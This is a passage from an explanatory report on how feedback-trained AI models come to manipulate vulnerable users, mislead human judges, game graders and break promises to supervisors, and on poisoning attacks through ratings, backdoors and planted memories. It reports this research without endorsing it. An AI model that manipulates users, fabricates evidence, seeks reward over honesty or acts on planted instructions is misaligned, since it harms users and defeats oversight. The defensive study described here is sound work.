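The word "gullible" might have made gameable users easy to identify, so the researchers tried other clues, this time with half of the users gameable. In one version, the notes differed only in that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target people who liked red, and did so faster than in the original version. The researchers suggest that describing someone as gullible may have made the safety-trained model more careful at first.

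In another version, gameable and other users opened with identical messages, so the model could only tell them apart by their later replies. It gave harmful answers in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others. If only 2% of users were gameable and the error rates stayed the same, this clue would be too weak, because only about 7% of the people who got harmful answers would be gameable. With ratings like Maya's and Tom's, the model would lose far more than it gained. Targeting a small minority therefore requires a strong clue, which the notes provided in the 2% experiment. Commercial assistants with memory also put notes about the user into the context.

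The researchers also asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before answering, which it had not done in training. They gave it two versions of the same man, three days off methamphetamine and afraid of losing his job. When the notes about him suggested that he depended on the chatbot, the model reasoned that he needed the drug to keep working. When they described him as open to other ways of managing stress, it reasoned about the dangers of relapse. The model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, so a developer who searched its reasoning for malicious plans would seldom find one. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer, so it is weak evidence of why the model gave harmful advice.

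### Why the safeguards fell short

Williams and colleagues added examples from general safety datasets to every round of training. In the therapy setting, this did little to reduce the harm, even when the safety examples made up 75% of the data. The examples didn't come from conversations with the simulated users, so they probably taught the model little about how to treat the ones who rewarded bad advice.

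They also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried a general instruction, a list of principles and a five-point harm scale, and in another version used the rejected conversations as thumbs-down examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model learned to talk customers out of booking instead.

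A filter removes only the tricks it detects. The ones it misses still get high ratings, so training makes them more common. In the booking setting, GPT-4o-mini, which served as the filter, missed many of them even though it was told that users could not see errors and that hiding an error was deception. In the therapy and politics settings, it removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the model being trained still learned to give harmful answers from the borderline conversations that remained.

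Standard tests mostly missed the change. Williams and colleagues used two tests of sycophancy. In one, the user hints at an answer to a quiz question, and in the other, the user asks for feedback on work they say they like or dislike. A third test measures how often a model completes sentences with toxic language. The trained models often scored about the same as the original, and the difference disappeared when only 2% of the therapy users had been gameable. These tests contain no failed bookings or notes about vulnerable people, so they seldom trigger the behaviour the model learned. The safety examples improved the test scores without fixing that behaviour, so a company relying on the scores would have wrongly concluded that its remedy had worked.

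Examining the conversations used in training helps detect manipulation. A language model judging them could identify most of the open encouragement in the therapy and politics settings, but it often missed subtle steering in the other two. Outside testers usually can't examine these conversations because they don't have the developer's data.

Newer tests measure manipulation directly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments in which people in the US, the UK and India discussed public policy, finance or health with a model. The researchers measured how often the model used manipulative tactics and, separately, whether participants changed their beliefs or made different choices with real stakes. Such a test could detect manipulation that a quiz would miss. But if a model had learned to target 2% of users, the test would need enough of those users among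 its participants to detect the effect.

### Evidence from human judges

The most obvious weakness of the Williams experiment is that its users were simulated. The researchers acknowledge that parts of it were unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always failed and harmful choices that led to better ratings later in the conversation. They reply that they aimed to show that manipulation can emerge, not to measure how often it does, and that only a small minority of real users would need to reward manipulation for it to emerge. Anthropic's study of rated Claude conversations supports the premise that some users would, since conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs or choices received more thumbs-up than average.

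Williams and colleagues did not test on real people because it would have been expensive and possibly unethical. They point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms known to train on user feedback. This suggests a link but does not show that the training caused these cases. They also cite an experiment with human judges from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024).

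Wen and colleagues trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the passages, they used two reward models, one trained on people's choices on Chatbot Arena and the other on people's judgements of similar arguments. They rewarded programs for passing the two easiest of the available tests, because human reviewers in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

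The researchers then hired 35 people, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students, who had ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an output came from before or after the reinforcement learning.

| Task and source of reward | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs judged correct before training | Wrong outputs judged correct after training |
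|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, Chatbot Arena choices | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Passages, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs were barely more accurate after training. The question-answering model had become better at inventing plausible evidence and keeping its arguments consistent. The programming model wrote more tangled code, so the students relied more on their own simple tests, which its faulty programs often passed. The researchers also tried a detector based on a model's internal activity. It worked well on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than chance on the programming model.

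However, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious problems in the code behind these results. During training, the software cut the passages so short that in about 86% to 88% of cases the model could not have worked out the answer. The reward models were never given the passages at all. Training could therefore reward arguments for sounding right, with little means of favouring those that were correct. The software also cut some programming problems short.

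Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version with full passages, a newer model and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though the reward hacking did not return. They did not rerun the other two versions or the tests with human judges. The original researchers told them that they had left out the text intentionally, to reflect the conditions under which people often evaluate answers, but the original paper did not mention the omission.

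People in the study approved more wrong answers, so the experiment still shows that a model can learn to mislead human judges when its training rewards persuasiveness and includes little information about what is true. It doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training with paid raters. That weakens part of the reply by Williams and colleagues. They had argued that paid raters should be harder to game than users, because a model usually knows nothing about the raters, and that the results from Wen and colleagues were therefore a conservative estimate.

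Micah Carroll co-wrote both the Williams study and the critique. The critique accepts that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and notes that user feedback has already caused this in real products. It questions whether Wen and colleagues showed the same thing for standard training with paid raters.

### Rewarding persuasion directly

Williams and colleagues also trained three sizes of Google's Gemma-2, the largest with 27 billion weights, and found the same rise in harmful behaviour. An earlier method, which trained models to imitate the highest-rated conversations, gave similar results but more slowly and less reliably. So the effect does not depend on one model or on KTO, though even the largest Gemma-2 is small by current standards.

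More recently, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) rewarded models directly for persuasion. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, they trained two small Qwen models to argue for the prosecution in historical cases from London's Old Bailey court. After each of three rounds, a larger model playing a juror reported how likely it was to convict. The reward was almost entirely the change in that probability. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could check whether the models had invented a claim.

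Training the smaller model with a stubborn juror, who began at a 10% chance of conviction, raised the average shift in the juror's belief from 49 to 86 percentage points. Invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. The model used false information in nearly all cases after this training, compared with 73% after training with a neutral juror. Honest tactics such as logical argument also went with larger shifts in belief, and the reward did not depend on whether the persuasion was honest.

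Some of the invented claims may not have been deliberate. When Wei and colleagues asked the models whether these claims were true, later checkpoints were worse at recognising them as false. Training the models to spot invented claims did not reliably make them more honest. The best results came from combining instructions about acceptable tactics, a small set of honest examples and a penalty for dishonest tactics. But the penalty, like the filter in the Williams experiment, depends on a judge recognising the tactic. In Wei's experiment, the same model identified invented claims and played the juror.

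Models can also manipulate users without any new training. The benchmark *CogManip* (2026) instructs an assistant to pursue a goal such as steering the user towards one option or making them more dependent. Models given such a hidden goal tended to use emotional tactics that weakened the user's resistance.

### Siding with the grader

The strongest evidence from a large commercial model concerns automated graders. In July 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, tested checkpoints of OpenAI's o3. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the model was trying to do what people intended or whatever it believed would score well. These aims usually lead to the same behaviour, so the researchers had to make them conflict.

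To change the model's beliefs, the researchers trained copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, the preferences were reversed. The researchers described these preferences only in the documents, because including them in the test prompt might reveal that it was a test and change the model's behaviour.

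In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then either break the promise or leave a coding task unfinished.

| Checkpoint of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before it learned from any documents, so the main effect was that believing the grader valued honesty made the model behave honestly. A second test, in which the model had to falsify records to succeed, showed a similar pattern. The researchers also looked at harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, later checkpoints increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference over that of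 users or OpenAI's leadership. Choices between users' and leadership's preferences changed much less across checkpoints, so the model had not simply become more responsive to every authority.

Training a model to cheat strengthened its tendency to shift towards the grader's preference. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to pass coding tasks by tampering with the tests. On one choice of coding style, this version shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

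None of these models manipulated a person, and the o3 checkpoints came from a training run focused on capabilities, without safety training. The researchers studied only one such run, mostly on short coding tasks, and the invented documents may have changed the models in unintended ways. But the results show that a large model can learn to aim for the score itself, in the limited sense that its behaviour changes with what it believes will score well. If the score came from users' ratings, the same tendency could lead a model to work out what each user would reward.

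### Short conversations

In the Williams experiment, the model had only one or two turns with each user. The researchers also tried training over up to ten turns, but this training was so unstable that it produced no more harm than the shorter conversations did. They expect better training methods to make long-term manipulation more effective. Carroll's theory only partly supports this expectation, because planning over a longer period can also lead a system to avoid tricks that would eventually lose a user's trust.

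The effect of a longer view therefore depends on whether the harm ever shows up in the ratings. A customer given a false booking confirmation will find out at the airport, and if the company counted the customer's complaint as feedback, it would be penalising the lie. But someone whom an assistant has gradually persuaded to depend on it may keep rating it highly, as Bob did.

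## Can someone deliberately corrupt what an assistant learns from feedback?

In feedback poisoning, an attacker deliberately gives dishonest feedback to change what a model learns. The models in the Williams experiment, by contrast, learned to manipulate users without anyone trying to teach them to.

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that picked up new language from the people who talked to it. CNN (2016) reported that in less than a day Tay was praising Hitler and posting hatred of feminists. Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack", but users had also found that Tay would repeat whatever they told it to. Repeating a sentence on command requires no learning, so the episode is better evidence that hostile users will try to corrupt a chatbot than that they can corrupt what it learns.

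### Helpers and trolls

Meta prepared for malicious feedback when it released BlenderBot 3, a public chatbot, in August 2022. People could give each message a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and Meta wanted to learn from honest users ("helpers") while ignoring malicious ones ("trolls"). Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested ways of telling them apart in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*. They trained a small model on 200 examples, labelled by simulated users, to recognise unsafe messages. The model misclassified 4% of new messages when every user was a helper, and 31% when half were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

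The best defence checked both users and individual labels. The researchers trained models on part of the data and had them predict the labels in the rest. The software discarded individual labels that disagreed with the predictions, and everything from users who disagreed too often. This cut the error rate to 12%, compared with 19% for checking labels one by one.

The same defence raised the error rate from 21% to 28% against "gaslight trolls", who submitted only unsafe messages that were hard to recognise and always marked them safe. Ju and colleagues suggest that this was partly because there were no correctly labelled examples of such messages.

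Filtering also did little for feedback from BlenderBot's real users. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, classified about 30% of participants as adversarial or toxic, but much of their feedback seemed genuine. Removing votes from suspicious accounts raised a reward model's accuracy only from 80.7% to 82.0%. A reward model trained on about a quarter as many labels from paid workers reached 88.8%, although paid workers had also labelled the test examples, which favoured that model.

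Honest disagreement makes it harder to filter out dishonest feedback. According to *BlenderBot 3* (2022), paid reviewers agreed with only 70% of users' likes and 79% of their dislikes. A filter that treats disagreement as a sign of dishonesty will exclude some honest people with unusual opinions.

### Two targets

An attacker can try to change the shared model or the memory an assistant keeps about a single user. The two attacks differ in whom they harm and who could notice.

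| | Attack on the shared model | Attack on one user's memory |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it harms | Potentially everyone who uses the new checkpoint | The person whose account holds the false note |
| When it takes effect | After the next round of training and release | As soon as a later conversation uses the note |
| How long it lasts | Until further training weakens it or the company restores an earlier checkpoint | Until someone deletes the note or the system replaces it |
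| Who can detect it | Mainly the company, which holds the ratings and the training data | The user, if the product displays the note, or a company that looks for the same text across accounts |

### What an ordinary account can teach a model

Chatbot users control only their requests and ratings, and can't write the chatbot's answers or edit its training data. In the MIT-led study *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether that is enough to change the model weights that all users share. In their attack, the user makes requests that lead the model to produce a chosen falsehood some of the time, and rates those answers highly. If the company trains on those ratings, the model may repeat the falsehood to someone who asks an ordinary question.

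The researchers trained Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, using KTO, the method for learning from single ratings. The attacker supplied 200 of the 2,000 rated answers in the training set, and the rest came from a public dataset that stood in for honest users.

The first experiment measured an upper bound on the attack's effect by giving the attacker direct access to the training data, which an ordinary user would not have. The trained model chose the planted falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions and stated it in 93% of open-ended answers. Its score on a short test of general ability was 62.9%, compared with 63.2% before the attack, so a company relying on such a test would not have noticed the problem.

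An attacker limited to requests and ratings had less success:

| What the attacker promoted | Multiple-choice questions | Open-ended requests |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about an invented animal | Rose from 5% to between 51% and 65% | No effect with up to 2,000 poisoned examples |
| False financial news | Rose from 34% to 80.7% | No effect with up to 2,000 poisoned examples |
| Insecure code | Rose to 53% | 60% |

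General test scores again stayed about the same. Each multiple-choice question had two options, so a model guessing at random would choose the falsehood half the time. A rise from 5% to 51% therefore shows that the model had stopped rejecting the claim, but not that it had come to favour it. The figures of 65% and 80.7% are stronger evidence that a model favoured the falsehood.

When the researchers asked openly about the animal or the news, the model went back to its normal answers. It took 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000 to produce poisoned answers even 16% of the time. Insecure code was much easier to teach. The model learned to write code that switches off the check that a program is talking to the genuine website. The code still works, so a programmer might well accept it. The model already knew how to switch off this check, and Hillel and colleagues suggest that making an existing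 habit more common is easier than replacing what a model knows with a new claim.

The training method also matters. The researchers repeated the invented-animal test with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers instead of single ratings. They describe the effect as comparable, but their figures are only 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open-ended ones.

### Why the number can matter more than the share

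Millions of honest ratings can fail to outweigh those of one dishonest user, because most of them are about other questions. Almost nobody asks about an invented animal, so almost nobody votes against the false answer. Hillel and colleagues propose that poisoned examples all push the model's weights in one direction, while ratings of recipes and cover letters push them in unrelated directions and cancel little of the effect. In their test with financial news, 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones still led the model to choose the false headline 73% of the time.

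Larger experiments with other kinds of training data found the same pattern. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights from scratch. They added documents that taught the models to write gibberish after a certain phrase. A hidden response to a trigger like this is called a backdoor. At every model size, 250 documents were enough, but 100 were not. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the poison made up 0.00016% of its training tokens. When the researchers fine-tuned a finished assistant to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed.

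However, a few hundred examples aren't enough to teach a model every behavior. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) compared a simple backdoor with a hidden loyalty to one party. The model needed fewer than 900 examples to learn to give a fixed reply to a fixed phrase, but about 60,000 to learn the loyalty, which still appeared in only 70% to 77% of the cases where it should have. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) likewise reports that when 0.01% or less of the training data was poisoned, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts.

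Clean data can strengthen an attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. When the researchers trained a copy of the original model on these lists alone, it never answered in German. But when they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the trained model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

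Clarke and colleagues explain this as an effect of contrast. With only the poisoned lists, nothing in the data shows whether the German influence belongs to the task or to the name. The ordinary lists involve the same task without the influence, so the name becomes the remaining explanation. Their attacker needs control over the training answers, so the experiment does not directly test dishonest votes. Still, the result means that a company could train a model on suspicious data alone, find no effect, and wrongly conclude that the data was safe.

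### Planted memories

An attacker can corrupt an assistant's memory of one user by getting a sentence saved to it, without influencing the model's training. Microsoft (2026) documented companies doing this to promote themselves. Over 60 days, its security researchers examined links in email traffic and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies, in fields including health, finance and law. The companies hid the prompts behind helpful-looking links, such as "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, containing instructions to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source.

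These were legitimate businesses, and some had used free software made for the purpose. Microsoft counted attempts, so its figures don't show how many assistants saved the notes. Success varied between assistants and over time, and some of the tricks no longer worked on Microsoft's Copilot. But in the experiments in *Hidden in Memory* (2026), outside content led ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini models to store invented facts about a user.

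The victim has little reason to suspect anything. Suppose Ruth clicks such a button on a hotel chain's travel blog, and a month later asks for an itinerary. If the assistant recommends that chain, she will probably assume that it suits her tastes, since the assistant has used her notes that way before. She could read her stored memories and delete any she doesn't recognise, but only if the product shows them in full.

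### Which defences work?

A company could limit how much any one account affects training. If an attack needs 200 ratings and the company uses at most five from each account, the attacker needs 40 accounts. *Tuning without Peeking* (2025) describes a training method with a proven limit on the chance that a given number of manipulated ratings will change the final model. Under that limit, an attacker facing 100 times as many users needs about ten times as many ratings in each round to have the same chance. Souly and colleagues found that the number needed stays nearly constant in ordinary training.

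Giving reliable raters more influence is another option. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) tests this on the system X uses to add context notes to posts. The researchers altered the votes of 1,000 out of about 173,000 raters to make them partisan, random or always positive. Their method gave an honest rater a higher reliability score than an attacker about 96% of the time. But unusual voting stands out on X because many people rate the same note, whereas usually only one person sees a chatbot's answer.

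Companies can also filter out contrived conversations before training. Requests designed to draw out a particular falsehood may look odd, especially when one account sends hundreds of them, though Hillel and colleagues did not test a filter. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty*, a language model reviewed the training data. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, the model gave its highest level of concern to seven samples, five of which were poisoned. When about 3% was poisoned, it gave that rating to three samples, one of which was poisoned. That may be enough to raise an alarm, but so few samples are weak evidence. Reviewing the data would not help with Clarke's lists of numbers, because no reviewer would find German in them.

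For some tasks, a company can avoid the problem by using an automatic check instead of votes. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that when the reward comes from a check of, for example, whether an answer is correct, there are no outside preferences to poison. No such check exists for whether a speech is moving or a reply is too long.

Defending against planted memories requires a different check, which is to verify where each note came from. In *Forget to Improve* (2026), attacks on small models succeeded about 80% of the time without this check and never with it. When attackers forged the origin of 15 notes, their success rate rose from zero to 30%. The check may be hard to add to existing products, since *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) concludes that current systems have no robust way to track the origin of what they store.

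An attacker can corrupt what an assistant learns even when the assistant correctly records the source. *Is it my preference?* (2026) describes an attack in which an assistant reads a truthful post about another person's preference and saves that preference as its own user's. The post contains no lie or forged identity, so a filter for false content or fake sources would let it through.

Testing the finished model for implanted claims is useful mainly when the tester knows what to look for. Someone who suspects a false story about a bank can ask the model about that bank. Without such a lead, the tester is unlikely to find the claim. Five methods of auditing a model from the outside detected the hidden loyalty in at most 3.3% of attempts.

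### What companies have not disclosed

It is unclear whether an ordinary user could poison a leading commercial assistant. Hillel and colleagues trained small open models directly on user ratings, whereas OpenAI, for example, combines users' votes with other reward signals. Hillel's team contacted the major providers but could not evaluate any private safeguards. Souly and colleagues did not show that their backdoors survive realistic post-training, and they found that further training on clean data slowly weakened one of them.

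An outsider would need to know how many ratings a company accepts from one account, whether it trains on them directly or through a reward model, and what it filters out. The time between collecting feedback and releasing a new model also matters. Cursor's five-hour loop left its staff far less time to spot a suspicious cluster of ratings than staff have at a company that retrains every few months.

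## Does a behaviour rewarded in one setting stay in that setting?

Training can spread a behaviour well beyond the conversations in which a company rewarded it, even when all the feedback is honest. In 2026, OpenAI traced its models' frequent mentions of goblins to a reward that applied only to one optional ChatGPT personality.

### How habits travel

A model uses the same weights in every kind of conversation, so training that makes a phrase more likely in one context changes weights that the model also uses in all the others. A model can learn to limit a behaviour to one context, but only from its training data. In the experiment by Clarke and colleagues, for example, the ordinary lists written for other users taught the model to answer in German only for Michael. A reward that applies in just one setting provides no such contrast, because it never lowers the score of the same behaviour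 elsewhere.

The essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes training as selecting among "cognitive patterns", computations inside the model that influence its behaviour. A pattern gains influence the more it leads to rewarded behaviour, though its influence also depends on how likely the pattern was to begin with. If the pattern behind a rewarded joke is something like "be playful when explaining things", it will also produce jokes in conversations where nobody rewarded them.

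Habits can also pass from one model to the next through training data. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) describes modern post-training as a series of rounds, each training the model on newly generated responses. If those responses contain an odd habit, a later model can pick it up by imitation, without being rewarded for it.

### Where the goblins came from

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case where both of these things seem to have happened. In November 2025, after the release of GPT‑5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. Staff began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across a few goblins and gremlins asked them to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. This did not look especially alarming at the time, because one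 "little goblin" in an answer is harmless and no test score had fallen.

With GPT‑5.4, users and staff noticed an even bigger increase. This time OpenAI found that mentions of the creatures were concentrated among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Its system prompt instructed the model to be a playful, enthusiastic mentor, which explained some of the whimsy. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

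Training contributed as well as the system prompt. OpenAI had trained its models to adopt the personality, using a reward signal meant to encourage a nerdy style. Staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare responses to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The Nerdy reward tended to score the responses with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets they checked, which nobody had intended.

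The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was in the context, so it did not explain why a third of the goblin mentions appeared without the prompt. OpenAI therefore tracked how often the creature words appeared during training, with and without the prompt, and found that the two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. To use invented figures, if the rate with the prompt had doubled from 2% to 4%, the rate without it would have grown from 0.1% to about 0.2%. A habit can spread widely in this way and still look as if it belongs to one personality.

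OpenAI then reused some of the model's responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which taught later versions the same habit. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT‑5.5 found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also found mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

After OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, GPT‑5.4 Thinking mentioned the creatures less often. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured creatures, and it filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT‑5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT‑5.4 did without the Nerdy prompt. Employees noticed as soon as they began testing GPT‑5.5 in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt to suppress the mentions.

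The evidence that the habit spread from the Nerdy training is good but not conclusive. The two rates could have risen together because some other part of training favoured mentions of creatures in every setting. But the Nerdy reward stood out immediately when staff compared the reward signals, and the fine-tuning data could plausibly have carried the habit into GPT‑5.5. OpenAI does not report retraining a model without the Nerdy reward, which would have been the most direct test.

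### A personality reward and a user's heart

OpenAI designed the reward behind the goblin habit to support a personality feature. The reward did not come from user ratings, and users' main role was to complain about the result. So the case is not evidence that users like goblins or that their votes caused the habit.

It still matters for user feedback, because reinforcement learning adjusts the same weights whatever the source of the score. Meta's models showed a similar effect with hearts, a signal that did come from users. They carried the habit of saying goodbye from the end of a conversation to its beginning.

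Goblins and goodbyes are also unusually easy to find, because staff can search millions of responses for a word and plot how often it appears. If users had instead rewarded a gentler tone in conversations about grief, and the model had also become gentler when reviewing business plans or code, staff could not have found the change by searching for a single word.

### Corrections applied too widely

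Users can say where a written correction applies, which seems to make it safer than a reward, but models have trouble respecting such limits. In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) tried six ways of teaching a small model, Mistral-7B, each of 100 pieces of feedback that applied only in certain situations, such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." They then tested the model on prompts where the rule applied and prompts where it didn't.

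Simple rules or GPT-4 compared each new response with the original model's response. On relevant prompts, a score of 1 meant the new response followed the feedback much better, and −1 meant much worse. On irrelevant prompts, the researchers measured how far the behaviour had moved in either direction, so the ideal score was 0.

| Method | Improvement where the feedback applied | Change where it did not apply |
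|---|---|---|
| Put the feedback in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 |
| Put it in the prompt and have the model first reason about whether it applies | 0.402 | 0.246 |
| Train on corrected answers | 0.470 | 0.269 |
| Train on corrected answers, plus original answers to irrelevant prompts | 0.367 | 0.133 |
| Train on pairs of original and corrected answers, using DPO | 0.326 | 0.517 |
| C3PO, the researchers' own method | 0.563 | 0.150 |

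Putting the feedback in the prompt changed no weights, and the prompt told the model to apply the feedback only where relevant. Yet the model's behaviour on prompts unrelated to the feedback changed almost as much as with DPO, the worst method in that respect. So shared weights are not the only reason corrections spread. OP-Bench found that, in more recent models, a note in a user's memory can also affect conversations where it isn't relevant.

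C3PO teaches a model to follow feedback only where it applies. Suppose a user wants only code in answer to specific Python questions. GPT-4 writes prompts where this applies, such as a request for a basic queue in Python. It also writes similar prompts where it doesn't, such as whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing. A third set contains unrelated questions, such as when the Haitian revolution began. The model answers all of them, then revises its answers to the relevant prompts to follow the feedback.

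Training then minimises the sum

loss = preference loss + λ1 × copying loss (unrelated prompts) + λ2 × copying loss (similar-looking prompts).

The preference loss falls as the model favours its revised answers more on the relevant prompts. The copying losses rise if the model becomes less likely to give its original answers on other prompts. The numbers λ1 and λ2 set how strongly training protects the old behaviour.

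Stephan and colleagues also tested a stricter version of their method. On prompts where the feedback didn't apply, it was meant to preserve the probability of every possible next token, not just the answers the model had given. This made the model much worse at following the feedback where it did apply. They suggest that allowing some subtle changes elsewhere may help.

This is early work on a small model, and half of the feedback came from the researchers. Each piece of feedback was a single sentence with a fairly clear scope, whereas real users rarely explain where their complaints should apply. Someone who writes "too long" under a summary probably doesn't know whether they would want shorter recipes too.

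### Sorting feedback before training

In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) try to use the original request to work out how widely feedback should apply. Their method, SLIFT, first splits a user's message into separate points, because one message may correct an error, express a preference and ask for something new. A model then labels each point as Fix, Spec or Null.

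A Fix is something every good answer to the original request must have, such as a correct fact. A Spec is an optional refinement, such as an analogy about kitchens. Null covers everything that is not reliable evidence about how to answer the original request, including a new request for a poem. The same words can receive different labels. "Too long" is a Fix if the user had asked for 100 words and received 600, but a Spec if the user had set no limit and a long answer would also have been reasonable.

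SLIFT uses points labelled Fix to train an adapter called the Generalist, which changes how the model answers by default. Points labelled Spec train a second adapter, the Specialist, which takes the request and the Generalist's answer as input and either keeps the answer or outputs a suggested refinement. Points labelled Null train neither adapter to do anything new.

In real conversations from the WildFB dataset, one of the study's models labelled 19.4% of the points as Fixes, 42.9% as Specs and 37.7% as Null. By this standard, only about a fifth of what users wrote justified changing a model for everyone. Don-Yehiya and her co-authors found a higher share, 47.9%, but they tested instead whether the feedback should apply to anyone asking the same question.

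Separating the updates helped somewhat. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, a model with 14 billion weights scored 65.9% before any of this training and 69.7% with the full system. The score was 67.6% when the researchers sent both Fixes and Specs to the Generalist, and 57.6% when they trained the Specialist only on cases where it should change an answer. Without examples of leaving a good answer alone, the Specialist apparently made changes that broke instructions the answer had already followed.

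These scores measure the quality of answers, not how far a correction spread, so they are only indirect evidence that SLIFT limits a correction to the setting where it was given. Real feedback was much harder to learn from than simulated feedback. Another model judged that 97.0% of the simulated users' tasks came with clear, specific and usable feedback, compared with 50.4% of tasks from real users. Gains on new questions from the real-user dataset were only about one percentage point.

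### From narrow training to broad misbehaviour

The most worrying version of this problem is emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model misbehave in many unrelated ways. In the best-known example, reported in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT‑4o on thousands of examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The resulting model sometimes gave malicious advice or argued that AI should enslave humans, in conversations that had nothing to do with programming.

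The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was just as insecure, so the model seems to have learned from what the examples implied about the assistant. Betley's result suggests that a company can't predict the effects of a reward from the rewarded words alone, because the effects may also depend on why those words seem appropriate in the conversation.

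Ordinary user feedback may not have the same effect. The researchers chose every example to show the same bad behaviour, whereas a company's feedback comes mostly from harmless conversations. They also trained the model to imitate finished examples rather than rewarding its own responses. Finally, Williams and colleagues ran standard tests on their manipulative models, and the results don't suggest that the models were broadly malicious, though the tests could have missed some changes.

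Reward hacking is a more likely link between user feedback and emergent misalignment. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) cites work suggesting that a model that learns to cheat on its tasks could go on to deceive people or sabotage research. It is unclear whether milder cheating, such as Composer's broken tool calls, would have wider effects.

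Hu, Ward and their co-authors use monitors to detect cheating, but instead of penalising it, they direct what the model learns from it into a separate set of weights, which they remove after training. In their experiments, this could also prevent cheating that the monitors had missed. So far they have tested the method only on small models with simple monitors.

Good behaviour can also spread beyond the setting in which it was rewarded. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded OpenAI models for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and awareness of risk in realistic situations from fields like health, science and education. The models improved on dozens of tests of good behaviour, including tests in fields the training did not cover, and the gains persisted when people tried to provoke bad behaviour.

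OpenAI did not publish the details of its training data, so Samyani and Jozdien (2026) built their own version for *Beneficial Trait RL*. They reproduced the main results on one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, but found much weaker effects on the others they tested. They suspect that their invented training situations weren't good enough for the newer models, or that those models had less room to improve. Either way, the effects of the same kind of reward can spread widely in one model and barely at all in another.

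### Which traits spread?

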